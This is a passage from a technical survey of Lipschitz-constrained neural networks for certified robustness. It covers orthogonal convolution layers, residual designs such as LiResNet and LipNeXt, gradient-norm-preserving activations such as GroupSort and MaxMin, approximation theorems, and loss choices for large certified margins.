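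Q rotates vectors by 90 degrees, turning (1, 0) into (0, 1) and (0, 1) into (−1, 0). If the entries of A are a and −a instead of 1 and −1, the angle is 2 arctan(a), which approaches 180 degrees as a grows but never reaches it. The transform never produces a mirror reflection. Most of its computation goes into inverting a matrix, which takes about c³ operations.

Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) replace the inverse with the matrix exponential

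exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

which is also orthogonal when A is skew-symmetric. For the same A, it gives a rotation by one radian, about 57 degrees. A program has to cut off the infinite series, which makes the result slightly inexact. In this example, five terms multiply every length by 0.994 and six terms by 1.0009. The six-term version is therefore no longer strictly 1-Lipschitz. SOC normally uses five terms in training and twelve in the finished network, and first scales A to a spectral norm of about 1 so that the error stays small.

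Block reflector orthogonal layers (BRO) avoid both the series and the large inverse. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* starts from a free matrix V with m rows and a smaller number n of columns, and sets

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the span of V's columns. Subtracting this projection from the vector twice reverses the part in that span and leaves the rest unchanged. If V is the single column (1, 1), the layer reflects (x, y) to (−y, −x).

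The inverse involves only an n × n matrix, so a thin V saves time and memory. If V were square, W would equal −I whatever values V had, so there would be nothing to learn. Even with a thin V, a single BRO layer cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, because W is always symmetric. A 90-degree rotation, for example, is not symmetric, but two reflections in a row can produce it.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, propose computing an orthogonal matrix L⁻¹V from the Cholesky decomposition VVᵀ = LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular. The Gram–Schmidt process, which makes the rows of V perpendicular one after another, gives the same matrix. The Cholesky method is typically about twice as fast as the Cayley transform. They use I + V in place of V, which makes several such layers in a row easier to train.

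### Why convolutions are harder

Normalising or orthogonalising a convolution's filter, or kernel, is not enough to stop the layer from amplifying a perturbation, because neighbouring positions of the kernel share some of their inputs. Suppose each output is 0.707 times a pixel plus 0.707 times its left neighbour. As a vector, this kernel has length 1, but the layer makes a row of equal pixels 1.414 times as large and turns a row that alternates between 1 and −1 into zeros.

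The constraint applies to the matrix that describes the convolution's effect on the whole image. Prach and Lampert give the example of a 3 × 3 kernel with 32 input and 32 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid. The kernel has 9,216 weights, but the full matrix is 32,768 × 32,768, with more than a billion entries.

One solution is to choose the kernel so that the full matrix satisfies the constraint. For AOL, Prach and Lampert compute the necessary inner products directly from the kernel, without building the full matrix. They inspected some of these inner products for one trained layer and found that almost all pairs of columns were close to perpendicular, although a few were clearly not.

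Reshaped kernel orthogonalization (RKO) reshapes the kernel into a matrix, orthogonalizes it with the Björck–Bowie algorithm and then scales it down because the patches it is applied to overlap. With a k × k kernel that moves one pixel at a time, each pixel contributes to at most k² outputs, so dividing by k is enough. In the one-dimensional example, each pixel contributes to two outputs, so RKO divides by √2 and the kernel becomes (0.5, 0.5). The convolution is then 1-Lipschitz, but it still erases the alternating row.

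Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) constructs convolutions that preserve lengths exactly. At each pixel, let P project the vector of channel values onto some subspace. A two-pixel kernel can then combine pixel xᵢ with its left neighbour xᵢ₋₁ as

Pxᵢ + (I − P)xᵢ₋₁.

The two parts are perpendicular, and if the image wraps around at the edges, each part of each pixel appears exactly once in the output, so the total length stays the same. BCOP combines horizontal and vertical steps of this kind into a k × k kernel. This requires 2k − 1 parameter matrices, each of which must go through the Björck–Bowie algorithm.

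A newer method, adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC), combines BCOP and RKO kernels. It supports strides, where the kernel skips positions, and dilation, where the kernel has gaps. *LipSSD* uses RKO for its standard convolutions and AOC for one dilated layer.

SOC also works on kernels, because each successive power of A in its series applies the same convolution once more. The original version runs these convolutions on every input and never computes a single kernel that could be stored.

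The other solution uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves of different frequencies. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each frequency separately. In the one-dimensional example with kernel (a, b), the convolution multiplies the constant row by a + b and the alternating row by a − b. With c channels, each frequency has its own c × c matrix of complex numbers, and the convolution preserves lengths if all these matrices do. Any formula for dense layers can therefore be applied to each frequency's matrix.

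A BRO convolution takes these steps:

1. It pads the image and the kernel with zeros to the same size, which reduces mixing between opposite edges.
2. It computes the Fourier transform of both.
3. At each frequency, it forms the reflection matrix from the transformed kernel and multiplies the image's channel vector by it.
4. It transforms the result back and crops the padding, which loses a little of the length.

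Cayley convolutions and layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) follow the same pattern with different formulas. LOT uses V(VᵀV)^(−1/2) and computes the inverse square root with ten steps of Newton's method. A 32 × 32 grid has 1,024 frequencies, so these methods handle up to 1,024 matrices per layer. Even after training, they need a forward and an inverse Fourier transform for every input, because the kernel that corresponds to the constrained matrices is usually as large as the image.

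Iterative methods can also fail to produce an orthogonal layer. In the BRO paper's experiments, LOT's Newton steps failed in this way with a common random initialization, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

### Residual layers

By the sum rule, an ordinary residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + K, where K is the Lipschitz constant of g, so the bound for the whole network grows with every block. Several designs keep the skip connection but prevent this growth.

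Convex potential layers (CPL), which come from *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), compute

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b),

where σ is usually ReLU. For small changes in x, each ReLU has a slope of 0 or 1. Let S be the diagonal matrix of these slopes. The layer then acts on the change as I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖². The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the whole expression lie between −1 and 1. This proves that the layer is 1-Lipschitz for any W. With a single input, a positive weight and no bias, the layer computes −|x|.

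SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), replace the single factor 1/‖W‖² with a separate factor for each hidden unit:

1/(Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ qⱼ/qᵢ).

The sum is AOL's bound with learned positive weights qᵢ on the units, and it can be computed without the power method. Suppose W multiplies two values by 2 and 1, and both ReLUs are on. CPL flips the sign of the first value but only halves the second, because it divides both units by the same norm. SLL can flip the sign of both without shrinking either.

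Both layers already contain an activation function, but Prach and colleagues found that adding further activations between them improved performance.

Simple wrappers can also turn any 1-Lipschitz function f into a 1-Lipschitz residual block. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), a software library of 1-Lipschitz layers, includes several. One computes the weighted average αx + (1 − α)f(x), with α between 0 and 1. Another applies f to half of the channels and leaves the other half unchanged.

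Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) introduced LiResNet in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. They point out that the bound 1 + K for a residual block x + g(x) is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction for the input that the block stretches most. If g rotates its input by 90 degrees, x + g(x) is only √2 times as long as x, although the bound is 2. Over ten such blocks, the product of the true constants is 32 and the product of the bounds is 1,024.

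Their solution is to make the added part linear, so that the block computes x + Conv(x) and the activation function comes after the sum. The sum is then equivalent to a single convolution, whose kernel is that of Conv with 1 added to the centre weight connecting each channel to itself. The power method can estimate the spectral norm of this convolution directly. Writing the block as x + Conv(x) rather than as an ordinary convolution makes a deep stack easier to train.

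A LiResNet consists of an initial convolution called the stem, a backbone of linear residual blocks, a neck that turns the grid of features into a vector, and a final classification layer. A common version has 12 blocks with 512 channels each and 49 million parameters. The training loss includes the product of the layers' estimated Lipschitz constants, which limits that product without fixing each layer's constant at 1.

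Hu and colleagues trained LiResNets, conventional residual networks and plain convolutional networks with 6, 12 and 18 blocks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Certified accuracy rose steadily with depth only for LiResNet. It hardly changed for conventional residual networks, and plain convolutional networks did worse at 12 blocks than at 6 and failed to train at 18.

BRONet builds on LiResNet. Its ImageNet version replaces the backbone's convolutions with BRO convolutions, and it replaces a learned downsampling layer with pooling that takes the Euclidean norm of groups of values. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process the photographs at 224 × 224 pixels.

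### Memory and speed

In 2024, Prach and colleagues compared the main convolutional designs using the same architecture and equal training time on one A100 GPU. They also worked out how computation and memory grow. The table gives the leading terms for the extra work of constraining the weights, where c is the number of channels, s × s the grid size, k × k the kernel size and t the number of iterations.

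| Layer | Work on each input | Extra operations on the weights | Stored numbers for the weights in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One convolution | None | c²k² |
| AOL | One convolution | c³k⁴ | 5c²k² |
| BCOP | One convolution | c³kt + c³k³ | c²kt + c²k³ |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms and products | s²c³ | 1.5s²c² |
| LOT | Fourier transforms and products | 4s²c³t | 4s²c²t |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training, 12 afterwards | c²k²t | c²k² |
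| CPL | Two convolutions | s²c²k² | c²k² + s²c |
| SLL | Two convolutions | c³k⁴ | 5c²k² |

For a layer with 256 channels, a 32 × 32 grid and a 3 × 3 kernel, a standard convolution stores about 0.6 million numbers for its weights. By these formulas, AOL stores 3 million, Cayley 100 million and LOT about 2.7 billion, or more than 10 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. SOC needs little extra memory for weights, but during training it must keep the results of several convolutions for each image, and it is slow in use.

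Later work has reduced some of this overhead. The BRO paper compared different layers in the same LiResNet architecture, removing backbone layers where necessary to fit into memory. Only 2 backbone layers fit with LOT and 6 with Cayley, while all 12 fit with BRO, SOC and SLL. BRO works in the Fourier domain, as LOT and Cayley do, so not every Fourier method needs as much memory as those two.

Kernel methods have also become more efficient. The 2023 LiResNet paper reported that Cayley, BCOP and SOC did not easily fit into memory at ImageNet's resolution. Boissin and colleagues report that on ImageNet, with 256 images per batch, a network with AOC layers takes at most 1.13 times as long as one with ordinary convolutions. AOC computes one explicit kernel and then runs a standard convolution, so the extra work of constraining the weights is done once for the whole batch. Their version of SOC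 likewise stores the exponential as a kernel after each update, which removes the original method's repeated convolutions on every image.

### Optimizers that keep the weights orthogonal

The third approach uses the optimizer, rather than a formula inside the network, to keep the weight matrices orthogonal. The weights start as orthogonal matrices, and every update produces another orthogonal matrix. These matrices form a smooth curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices.

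1. Backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient G, which usually points away from the surface.
2. The optimizer projects G onto the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the surface at W. The formula is g = G − W sym(WᵀG), where sym(B) = ½(B + Bᵀ).
3. A straight step along g would still leave the curved surface slightly. The optimizer therefore follows the surface by setting the new weights to W exp(−αWᵀg), where α is the learning rate.

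Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and G has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The symmetric part of G has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting it from G leaves g, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the same skew-symmetric matrix as in the Cayley example. With a learning rate of 0.1, a straight step gives a matrix with rows (1, −0.1) and (0.1, 1), which stretches every vector by a factor of about 1.005. A thousand such steps would compound to a factor of about 145. The exponential gives a rotation by 0.1 radians, or about 5.7 degrees, which preserves lengths exactly.

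The last step can also use the Cayley transform. Alternatively, the optimizer can take an ordinary gradient step and then find the closest orthogonal matrix. In each case, the network multiplies by its stored weights as usual, and only the optimizer's update needs extra computation. But Brau and colleagues know of no method that updates a convolution kernel this way while keeping the convolution 1-Lipschitz.

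### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this problem by building an image classifier without convolution kernels. The classifier's large weight matrices are all square and orthogonal, and it passes information between pixels by shifting some channels one pixel in each direction.

A kernel (a, b) applied to a single channel shows why shifts are a natural choice. It multiplies constant rows by a + b and alternating rows by a − b. Both factors must have size 1 to preserve lengths, so (a + b)² = (a − b)², and a or b must be zero. The convolution can therefore only move the row or flip its sign. Hu and colleagues state the same result for two-dimensional kernels on images that wrap around. It holds for kernels that are small relative to the image, but not in general. For example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves lengths on a ring of four pixels.

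Each LipNeXt block performs these operations:

1. It adds a learned number to each pixel position, which gives the network information about location. Adding a constant doesn't change the distance between two inputs.
2. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each pixel.
3. One sixteenth of the channels move up by one pixel, and equal shares move down, left and right. The remaining three quarters stay in place.
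4. The transpose Rᵀ reverses the first mixing.
5. A second orthogonal matrix M mixes the channels again, and the block adds a bias and applies a 1-Lipschitz activation function.

The shifts keep R and Rᵀ from cancelling. Together, the first four steps amount to an orthogonal convolution over a pixel and its four neighbours, similar to the projections in BCOP. The program computes this convolution using only matrix products and shifts, without building its kernel. Each block carries information one pixel further, so a deep network can combine distant parts of an image.

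Moving only a quarter of the channels gave 85.0 per cent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.0 per cent when all of them moved and 62.2 per cent when none did.

The other part of LipNeXt's design is an optimizer that needs less computation. Large networks train with small learning rates, so each update is a small rotation and the first few terms of the exponential are enough. If the Frobenius norm of the update matrix A is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses only I + A + ½A², which stretches a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. It uses more terms for larger updates and the full exponential when the norm exceeds 1. This reduces the extra work to at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC cannot reduce its work as much because it takes the exponential of the parameters themselves, which are not small.

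The small errors still add up, so LipNeXt replaces every weight matrix with the closest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. The optimizer also averages newer and older weights at regular intervals to stabilise training. It does this by adding up the recent updates, halving the total and applying it to the older weights as one rotation, because averaging the matrices directly would break the constraint (the average of I and −I, for example, is zero). Removing either the periodic correction or the averaging slightly reduced certified accuracy.

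The largest versions have 32 blocks with two matrices each. These matrices contain about 1 billion parameters in total with 4,096 channels, and about 2 billion with 5,792 channels. Hu and colleagues measured training time on ImageNet using a machine with eight H100 graphics processors. They trained the largest model on two such machines and converted its training time to the equivalent for one machine.

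| Network | Parameters | Minutes per pass through ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 5.3 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 |

The smaller LipNeXt has about 12 times as many parameters as BRONet but takes 15 per cent less time. Part of this advantage comes from training in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern processors handle especially fast. LiResNet needed 32-bit numbers because its training sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, and BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, for which low-precision support is limited. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of replacing convolutions with shifts.

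## Activation functions and what Lipschitz-constrained networks can represent

A stack of orthogonal layers is still linear, so a useful network needs activation functions between them. In a 1-Lipschitz network, these functions must not increase distances, but shrinking distances more than necessary reduces the certified radii, as it does in linear layers.

### Gradient norm preservation

ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it is 1-Lipschitz. During backpropagation, each unit multiplies its part of the gradient by its slope, so a unit with a negative input replaces that part with zero. Suppose a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, reaches two ReLU units. If the second unit's input is negative, the gradient becomes (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6. If each of five layers shrank the gradient by this factor, its length would fall to 0.078.

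A layer preserves the gradient norm if backpropagating through it leaves the gradient's length unchanged. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) identified this property as a requirement for expressive 1-Lipschitz networks. When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, backpropagation cannot lengthen the gradient, so a network can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere only if every layer preserves the gradient norm.

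Functions whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere give the best certificates. Consider a two-class classifier that predicts the sign of a single score f(x). If f is 1-Lipschitz, |f(x)| is a certified radius, and it cannot exceed the distance from x to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that the function equal to this distance has such a gradient. A score with a smaller gradient rises more slowly away from the boundary, so its certificate understates the distance.

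Anil and colleagues prove that networks with ordinary activation functions cannot have this property unless they are linear. The theorem assumes that every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1. It also assumes that the activation function is 1-Lipschitz, acts on each unit separately and never decreases as its input increases. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh all qualify. The proof works backwards from a single output:

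1. The last layer is one row of weights with length at most 1. Backpropagation multiplies each weight by the slope of its unit, which lies between 0 and 1.
2. The result can have length 1 only if the slope is 1 for every unit with a nonzero weight.
3. Those units only pass on their inputs, perhaps with a constant added, so the last two linear layers merge into one.
4. The same argument applies to each earlier layer, until a single linear layer remains.

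A second theorem shows that if a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix with a matrix whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function. Restricting the weights to orthogonal or semi-orthogonal matrices therefore does not rule out any of these functions.

### The absolute value

The absolute value |x| is a simple nonlinear function whose slope has size 1 everywhere except at zero. With ReLU, it equals

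ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

As a two-layer network, this has weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Both vectors have length √2. Dividing each by √2 satisfies the norm constraint but halves the output to |x|/2.

A network with one hidden layer cannot compute s|x| for any s above ½ if its incoming and outgoing weight vectors each have length at most 1. The slope of s|x| changes by 2s at zero. A unit that switches on or off there changes the network's slope by at most the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights. These products add up to at most 1, so 2s is at most 1.

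MaxMin is an activation function that takes two numbers and returns the larger one first. It produces |x| exactly, with the weights (1/√2, −1/√2) in both layers:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin sorts the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The second layer returns |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|.

Suppose a classifier has to separate inputs with |x| < 1 from those with |x| > 1. The MaxMin network can use the score |x| − 1, which at x = 3 equals 2, the exact distance to the boundary. The ReLU network can use |x|/2 − ½, which has the same boundary but certifies a radius of only 1 at x = 3.

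### GroupSort, MaxMin and β-Abs

GroupSort divides a layer's units into groups of equal size and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin is the case with groups of two, and FullSort treats the whole layer as one group. Artem Chernodub and Dimitri Nowicki had already proposed a function equivalent to MaxMin in 2016.

GroupSort preserves the gradient norm because, unless two values in a group are equal, sorting only reorders the entries of a very small change in the input, which leaves its length the same. It can still reduce the distance between points that are far apart. For example, MaxMin maps both (1, 3) and (3, 1), which are 2.83 apart, to (3, 1). The theorem about linear networks does not apply to GroupSort, because sorting compares units instead of acting on each one separately.

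The absolute value also preserves the gradient norm, but the theorem does not apply to it because it decreases for negative inputs. It folds space along an axis like a sheet of paper, so points on opposite sides meet but the paper does not stretch. An orthogonal matrix before the fold determines where the crease lies. Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin and the absolute value are equally expressive when all weight matrices have a spectral norm of at most 1.

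GroupSort networks can represent the same functions whatever their group size. MaxMin layers can sort a whole layer by repeatedly swapping neighbours, and FullSort can reproduce MaxMin if suitable biases keep the pairs' values in separate ranges. However, FullSort is often harder to train. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU (*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks*, 2020). Applying MaxMin to x and 0 gives ReLU(x) as the first output, so a MaxMin network can reproduce a ReLU network by pairing each unit with a constant zero.

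LipNeXt uses an activation function called β-Abs. In a layer with d channels, it takes the absolute value of the first βd channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 0.5 and a rotation before and after, it is the same as MaxMin:

1. A rotation by 45 degrees turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂)/√2.
2. β-Abs replaces x₁ − x₂ with |x₁ − x₂|.
3. The reverse rotation gives half of x₁ + x₂ + |x₁ − x₂|, which is the maximum, and half of x₁ + x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|, which is the minimum.

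LipNeXt already places learned orthogonal matrices between its activations, and these can absorb the rotations. β-Abs needs no comparisons between channels, and β controls how much of the layer is nonlinear. Hu and colleagues compared several settings on CIFAR-10, using a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters. The last three columns give certified robust accuracy at three Euclidean radii.

| Activation | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
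|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 84.4% | 72.7% | 58.0% | 42.6% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.5 | 84.6% | 72.9% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| β-Abs, β = 0.75 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| β-Abs, β = 1 | 84.3% | 72.5% | 58.1% | 42.3% |

The default, β = 0.75, is best in every column, but by at most one percentage point. MaxMin and β = 0.5 differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points although they are equally expressive, so some of the differences probably come from training. Hu and colleagues say the figures are lower at β = 1 because a layer can no longer pass its input through unchanged.

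### How much ReLU loses in practice

Anil and colleagues tested expressiveness on a task with a known optimum. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference between their value at a point and their average value on the sphere of radius 1 around it. The largest possible difference for a 1-Lipschitz function is 1, which a cone with its tip at that point achieves. The table gives the differences the networks achieved.

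| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Extra depth helped ReLU only slightly. FullSort did best here, despite having no theoretical advantage over MaxMin, because MaxMin needs many layers to do a full sort.

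The same kind of task measures how different two collections of images are. The Wasserstein distance between them is the largest difference in average value that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce. A trained network gives a lower bound on this distance, so a higher result means that the network came closer to the best function. Anil and colleagues compared MNIST digits with artificial ones from an image generator:

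| Method for constraining the weights | ReLU | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | 0.95 | 1.36 |
| Björck–Bowie orthogonalization | 1.40 | 2.16 |

Changing either the activation or the weight constraint raised the estimate by less than half, while changing both more than doubled it.

They also trained MNIST classifiers with orthogonal weights and scores scaled to allow a Lipschitz constant of 10. At the training images, the singular values of the GroupSort network's derivative matrix were mostly between 9 and 10, while those of the ReLU network were spread between 4 and 8. A tighter Lipschitz limit also made ReLU units stay on more often. In the worst case, about 10 per cent of units were on for every training image, so they acted linearly on those images. In an unconstrained network, almost no unit was on for more than 40 per cent of the images.

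The effect on classification was smaller. With orthogonal weights, the test error on MNIST was 1.54 per cent for ReLU and 1.25 per cent for MaxMin. In an unconstrained network on CIFAR-10, ReLU was slightly more accurate, at 95.3 per cent compared with 94.6 per cent for MaxMin, so the advantage of MaxMin depends on the constraint.

### The quadrature nonlinearity

The cosine and sine pair that Kuang and colleagues use in place of ReLU also preserves the gradient norm. They call it the quadrature nonlinearity. Its full form includes a learned positive scale λ for each unit and turns an input x into the two outputs

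λ cos(x/λ) and λ sin(x/λ).

This winds the number line around a circle of radius λ, so very small steps keep their length. Larger distances shrink because the straight line between two points on a circle is shorter than the arc, and inputs 2πλ apart map to the same point. Changing λ changes the function but not its Lipschitz bound.

Replacing biases with this pair can tighten the product bound. For example, sin(x) + sin(x + π) is zero for every x. Written as a network with biases, it has weights (1, 1) in both layers and a product bound of √2 × √2 = 2. By a standard identity, any weighted sum of shifted sines of x equals A cos(x) + B sin(x) for some A and B. Here A and B are both zero, so the pair's product bound is also zero.

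Kuang and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with the same penalty on the product bound, which isolates the effect of the activation. At the ten Lipschitz targets they tried on MNIST, the ReLU networks' training loss was 1.8 to 12 times that of the quadrature networks. In the autoencoder experiment with a 32-number code, the quadrature network's reconstruction error was 30 per cent lower than the ReLU network's.

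Gradient norm preservation alone cannot explain the autoencoder result. A MaxMin network also preserves gradient norms, but its error matched that of principal component analysis and was 30 per cent higher than the quadrature network's. The MaxMin network constrained its weights differently, however, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation.

### Approximating every 1-Lipschitz function

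Standard universal approximation theorems state that large enough neural networks can approximate any continuous function, but the networks used in their proofs usually have large Lipschitz constants. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot closely approximate x² on a wide interval, for example, because the slope of x² exceeds 1 beyond x = ½. The relevant question is whether 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

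Anil and colleagues answer it for one class of networks by adapting the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a classical result on approximating continuous functions. Take a collection of 1-Lipschitz functions with a single output, defined on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The collection must meet two conditions:

- For any two functions in the collection, their pointwise maximum and minimum also belong to it. Such a collection is called a lattice.
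- For any two different inputs x and y, and any numbers a and b that are no further apart than x and y, some function in the collection has the value a at x and b at y.

The collection then contains a function within any chosen error η of every 1-Lipschitz function g. The proof builds one in three steps:

1. Fix an input x. For every other input y, choose a function from the collection that equals g at both x and y. The second condition provides one because g is 1-Lipschitz.
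2. Each of these functions stays below g + η in some neighbourhood of its y. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the whole set. The minimum of the corresponding functions is below g + η everywhere and still equals g at x.
3. This minimum is above g − η near x. Repeat the construction for other choices of x until the neighbourhoods where this holds cover the set. The maximum of the resulting functions lies between g − η and g + η everywhere.

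MaxMin networks meet the first condition because a larger network can run two networks side by side and use a MaxMin unit to select the larger or smaller output. They meet the second because a single linear layer can take the required values at two points.

Running the networks side by side stacks their first weight matrices, so the choice of norm matters. Anil and colleagues require each row of the first matrix to have a Euclidean length of at most 1, and the absolute values in each row of later matrices to sum to at most 1. Stacking leaves the rows unchanged, so the larger network satisfies the same limits. But stacking can increase the spectral norm. Two 1 × 1 matrices containing the number 1 each have a spectral norm of 1, while the stacked matrix has a spectral norm of √2.

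The theorem therefore covers functions that are 1-Lipschitz with respect to Euclidean distances between inputs, but it constrains the hidden layers in the maximum norm. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with a spectral norm of at most 1 in every layer are also universal. In experiments, they found no 1-Lipschitz function that such networks failed to approximate. Brau and colleagues caution that the theorem does not transfer directly to the Euclidean setting, which most Lipschitz-constrained classifiers use.

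### ReLU in residual networks

ReLU can regain universality in a residual network. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b),

with τ between 0 and 2/‖W‖². At the largest τ, this is a convex potential layer. Subtracting the ReLU term from the input allows the layer to sort. Let W be the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2), with τ = 2 and no bias. For the input (1, 3), Wx is √2, the subtracted term is (−2, 2), and the output is (3, 1). For the input (3, 1), Wx is negative, so ReLU returns zero and the input passes through unchanged. The layer computes MaxMin exactly.

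Murari and colleagues first prove that networks of these layers, with a linear layer at each end, can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The result holds in the Euclidean norm on any closed and bounded set, if width and depth are unlimited. The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the first linear layer. Existing implementations limit that norm to 1, so the theorem does not show that they can approximate every such function.

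Their second theorem solves this problem with a new architecture that has explicit limits on every layer and a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs. The construction works because any 1-Lipschitz function made of finitely many linear pieces can be written as a maximum of minimums of linear functions with slopes of at most 1. The network keeps a copy of the input in d units and uses the other three to compute the next linear function, the running minimum and the running maximum.

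For CIFAR-10, the width would be 3,075 units. The depth grows with the number of pieces, and the theorem does not give the number of pieces a useful classifier needs. The work is theoretical, so it does not establish whether training would find these solutions.

### Networks with several outputs

Less is known about networks that output a vector, such as a classifier with a score for each of many classes. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to vector outputs in the maximum norm, but Brau and colleagues describe the general vector case as unknown. Murari and colleagues prove that residual networks can approximate any vector-valued function that is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves.

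One workaround is to approximate each output separately. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, does this with GroupSort networks. If each of m outputs is K-Lipschitz, the whole vector has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of at most K√m. For ten outputs with K = 1, the bound is about 3.16.

Certification can avoid this larger bound. If every score is 1-Lipschitz, the margin M can shrink by at most twice the length of the perturbation, as in the maximum norm. The certified radius is then M/2, compared with M/√2 when the score vector as a whole is 1-Lipschitz. Approximating the scores separately therefore reduces the radius by a factor of only √2, regardless of the number of classes.

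### Decision boundaries

A classifier only needs to rank the classes correctly, not to produce particular scores. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that the Lipschitz constraint therefore does not limit which classifiers a network can represent. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing the scores by L does not move the decision boundary, so both networks have the same accuracy and the same robustness to attack.

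The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at one image and a Lipschitz constant of at least 103. If the constant were exactly 103, dividing the scores by it would give a 1-Lipschitz classifier with a margin of 0.099 at that image. The certified radius would be 0.07, and the prediction would be as fragile as before.

Dividing each weight matrix of a plain ReLU network by its spectral norm, and rescaling the biases to match, makes every layer satisfy the Lipschitz constraint without moving the decision boundary. However, this divides the margins by the product of the spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, rather than by the constant itself. ReLU's limitations therefore reduce the radius that a network can certify but don't restrict which decision boundaries it can represent.

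Béthune and colleagues also prove that if two classes of inputs are a positive distance apart, a 1-Lipschitz GroupSort network can separate them without error. The network can approximate half the difference between an input's distances to the two classes. This function is 1-Lipschitz, has opposite signs on the two classes, and stays at least a fixed distance from zero on both, so a network that approximates it closely enough makes no mistakes.

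Their experiments used GroupSort networks with orthogonal weights, which the universality theorem does not cover. One network reached 99.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, after they replaced the labels with random ones. Fitting random labels requires a very irregular boundary, but it does not measure accuracy on new images. Another network learned the distance to the edge of a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve.

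The Lipschitz constraint limits the margins. In the two-class case, the scores of two inputs can differ by at most the distance between them. If inputs from different classes are 0.5 apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii add up to at most 0.5. This limit applies to every classifier, because the decision boundary has to pass between the two inputs. Within this limit, the training loss determines how a network trades accuracy for larger margins. Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the low accuracy in earlier work on 1-Lipschitz networks to poorly chosen loss settings.

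## Training networks for large certified margins

Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. The softmax function turns the network's scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers. The cross-entropy formula contains no distances between inputs. Brau and colleagues warn that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to its margins can produce certificates that are correct but close to zero.

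*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained an 18-layer Lipschitz-constrained ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, fixing the Lipschitz bound L at a different value in each run. At L = 128, clean accuracy was 88.6 per cent, but certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 was 0.8 per cent. Dividing that network's scores by 128 would make it 1-Lipschitz but leave its predictions and its small certified radii unchanged.

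The scale of the scores explains this result. At L = 128, a radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 25.6. With two classes, cross-entropy falls to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so almost no gradient is left to increase the margin further. The network was less fragile than its certificates suggest, since it still classified 32.8 per cent of images correctly under AutoAttack at the larger radius of 0.5.

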